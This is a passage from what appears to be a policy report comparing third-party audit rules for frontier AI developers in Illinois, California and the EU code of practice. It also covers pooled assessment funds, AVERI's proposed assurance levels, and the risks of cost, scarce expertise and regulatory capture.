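| What is published? | A summary and a redacted report | No audit findings required | Details of the auditor, but no audit findings required | If necessary, a summary of the developer's own report |

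All four texts let the developer choose the outsider. The bans on pay that depends on results still allow an ordinary fee from a client the auditor hopes to keep, a weakness they share with the researchers' open letter of September 2026. None of the texts requires the random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements used in the Gujarat experiment.

### What an Illinois audit covers

Illinois requires audits of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework, a set of written procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Once a year, an auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on these frameworks, explain any serious departures and assess the company's internal controls.

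The law specifies which topics a framework must cover, but the developer writes the procedures and sets the thresholds, so an auditor could find that a developer had fully complied with a weak framework. The audit would still check whether a company follows its own safety practices. Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to do this, and OpenAI left it out of its four agreements.

The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes under the Act, but the developer may require the auditor to read material on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer receives the finished report and has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

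The developer decides what to redact. The Act permits redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and the developer must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. The state's attorney general and emergency agency receive the redacted report. DLA Piper points out that no provision gives any state body an explicit right to the full version. But another section exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to hold some.

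This gap is serious because Illinois officials, unlike bank regulators, may have no more information to act on than anyone who visits the developer's website. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat. The higher figure is only 0.6% of the revenue at which the audit requirement begins.

The Act also leaves "financial interest" undefined. The rule clearly bars an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but it is less clear whether it covers a business partner such as Accenture. California's AB 1405 handles that case better because it also covers business relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence.

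Legislators argued over who would be qualified to do these audits. CNHI, a newspaper group, reported that the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate saw nothing in an early version of the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. The final text requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of advanced models. The industry group TechNet still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". The objection is partly right, since "substantially complied" calls for judgement. But financial auditors also use judgement, and the Illinois auditor at least has to describe the method and sign the result.

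### California's rules for auditors

California has written rules for auditors before requiring AI developers to hire them. SB 813 states that no developer has to use a verification organisation, and the office of its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted by MLex (2026), sees the two laws as a first step towards mandatory audits and expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

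An earlier version of SB 813 would have given developers legal protection for having their models certified by an approved organisation. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). This would have encouraged developers to get certified, but also to look for a lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a lawsuit but does not decide it.

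AB 1405 has the most detailed rules on personal ties. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that AI developers need in order to comply with California law. They may not audit systems they helped to build, and they may not assign anyone who worked for the developer on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months.

The rule about later jobs became weaker as the bill went through the legislature. Earlier versions barred an auditor from taking a job with the developer within 12 months of finishing an audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes for an offer afterward may still avoid offending the company. Licensed accountants are exempt from these independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards.

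An AB 1405 report must list anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in access or evidence. Readers of METR's heavily redacted assessment would want the same information. But the developer is the only party the auditor must give the report to, and AB 1405 does not require either of them to publish it.

### External evaluation under the EU code

Developers that sign the EU code must have independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, developers are exempt if their model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if they cannot secure a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts.

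The second exception could matter a lot. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. A developer might find no evaluator because none was available, or because its terms were so restrictive that good evaluators refused. The AI Office could tell which only if it knew what terms the developer had offered.

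Evaluators who are admitted should have good access to the model. The code's examples include chains of thought, signals from inside the model, and versions with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator who sees only the public version may learn that it refuses dangerous requests, but not what it could do if someone got past the safeguards.

The code's safety chapter (European Commission, 2025) defines independent evaluators as those with no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and free from its control in reaching conclusions. It does not specify how much income from one client amounts to dependence. A small firm that earned half its revenue from one developer would have trouble meeting the definition, while a large consultancy could take a much bigger fee and still qualify.

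The public may see little of the result. Signatories publish summaries of their own risk reports only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office can request much more, including detailed descriptions of tests and their results, so it can get more of the evidence than the regulator in Illinois. However, the public sees more of the auditor's own words in Illinois than in the EU.

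### Pooled funds

A pooled fund would stop developers from choosing and paying their assessors directly. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that leading AI companies contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the spending levels they cite, $19 billion to $100 billion a year, each company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, decide which assessors qualify, and select and pay them.

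Koivula and Tlaie want to avoid a repeat of Enron, the energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees and overlooked signs of fraud. Besides separating assessors' pay from the client, they would rotate assessors who work with a single company, give them a protected way to report interference, and punish companies that retaliate.

The plan resembles the Gujarat system but leaves out the repeat measurements, which may have been essential to that system's success. A fund could add them by sending a second team to repeat some tests without telling the first team which ones. That would cost more but would show how often two teams got different results on the same model.

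A voluntary fund could appoint an assessor whom a developer disliked, but it still could not make the developer open its files, and a company unhappy with the results could stop contributing. A government could deal with both problems by making contributions compulsory and giving the fund's assessors a legal right of entry.

Under a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, the federal government would license and oversee verification organisations, but large developers would still hire them, according to DLA Piper. Licensing might exclude incompetent auditors, but a developer could still choose the most sympathetic licensed auditor.

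### Assurance levels

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. AVERI has proposed four AI Assurance Levels to describe how thorough an audit was. At level 1, auditors examine a system for a limited time with limited access, much as outside evaluators do now. At level 4, they would monitor a developer continuously and be able to detect deliberate deception, with enough certainty to support an international treaty. AVERI recommends level 1 as the minimum for developers of advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

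Such a scale could prevent the common mistake of treating all independent reviews as equally well informed. METR had far less access for its October 2026 review of Anthropic than for its November assessment, yet a headline could call both independent reviews. Readers could learn from the level how far the auditor had to take the company's word. But like IARC's groups, the levels describe the strength of the evidence, not the size of the danger. A level 2 audit could find serious problems that a level 1 audit would miss because the auditor saw too little. Developers might still advertise a high level as though it were a safety rating.

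### Cost, expertise and capture

The most common objections concern cost. Californian officials estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Registration fees may cover some of this, but it is a lot for a register that tests no models itself. Cost is a weaker objection for developers. Koivula and Tlaie propose a contribution of one dollar for every $2,000 of capital spending, though staff time and delayed releases may cost a company more than the contribution.

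The shortage of expertise is harder to solve with money. The Frontier Model Forum notes that assessors lack common technical standards, so their results are hard to compare. Its members have an interest in keeping outside review flexible, and the forum describes developers as bringing in assessors at the times and depths the developers judge most useful. But Thurnherr and colleagues, who favour a broad mix of evaluators, also find that private companies hold much of the necessary expertise and data. Strict rules on past employment would further shrink the supply of experts. The FDA has the same difficulty with cancer specialists and handles it through published waivers, an option that California's 12-month rule lacks.

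Capture, in which an industry gains influence over the people meant to oversee it, can begin before any audit takes place. SB 813 requires the working groups that advise on its standards to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The chairs of the EU code's safety chapter say in a statement on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act that developers also gave feedback on drafts of the code. Excluding people who understand the technology would be a mistake, because the rules might then be unworkable, but developers may favour tests their own models already pass. Koivula and Tlaie's fund carries a similar risk, since they suggest that the Frontier Model Forum assemble its founding members and provide the first money.

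Governments can also choose panels to suit themselves, as the US Energy Department did when it picked five known sceptics to review climate science. The UN panel's wide membership offers some protection against this, because no single government appoints it. The European Commission selects the EU's panel, and it wants Europe's AI industry to be successful as well as safe.
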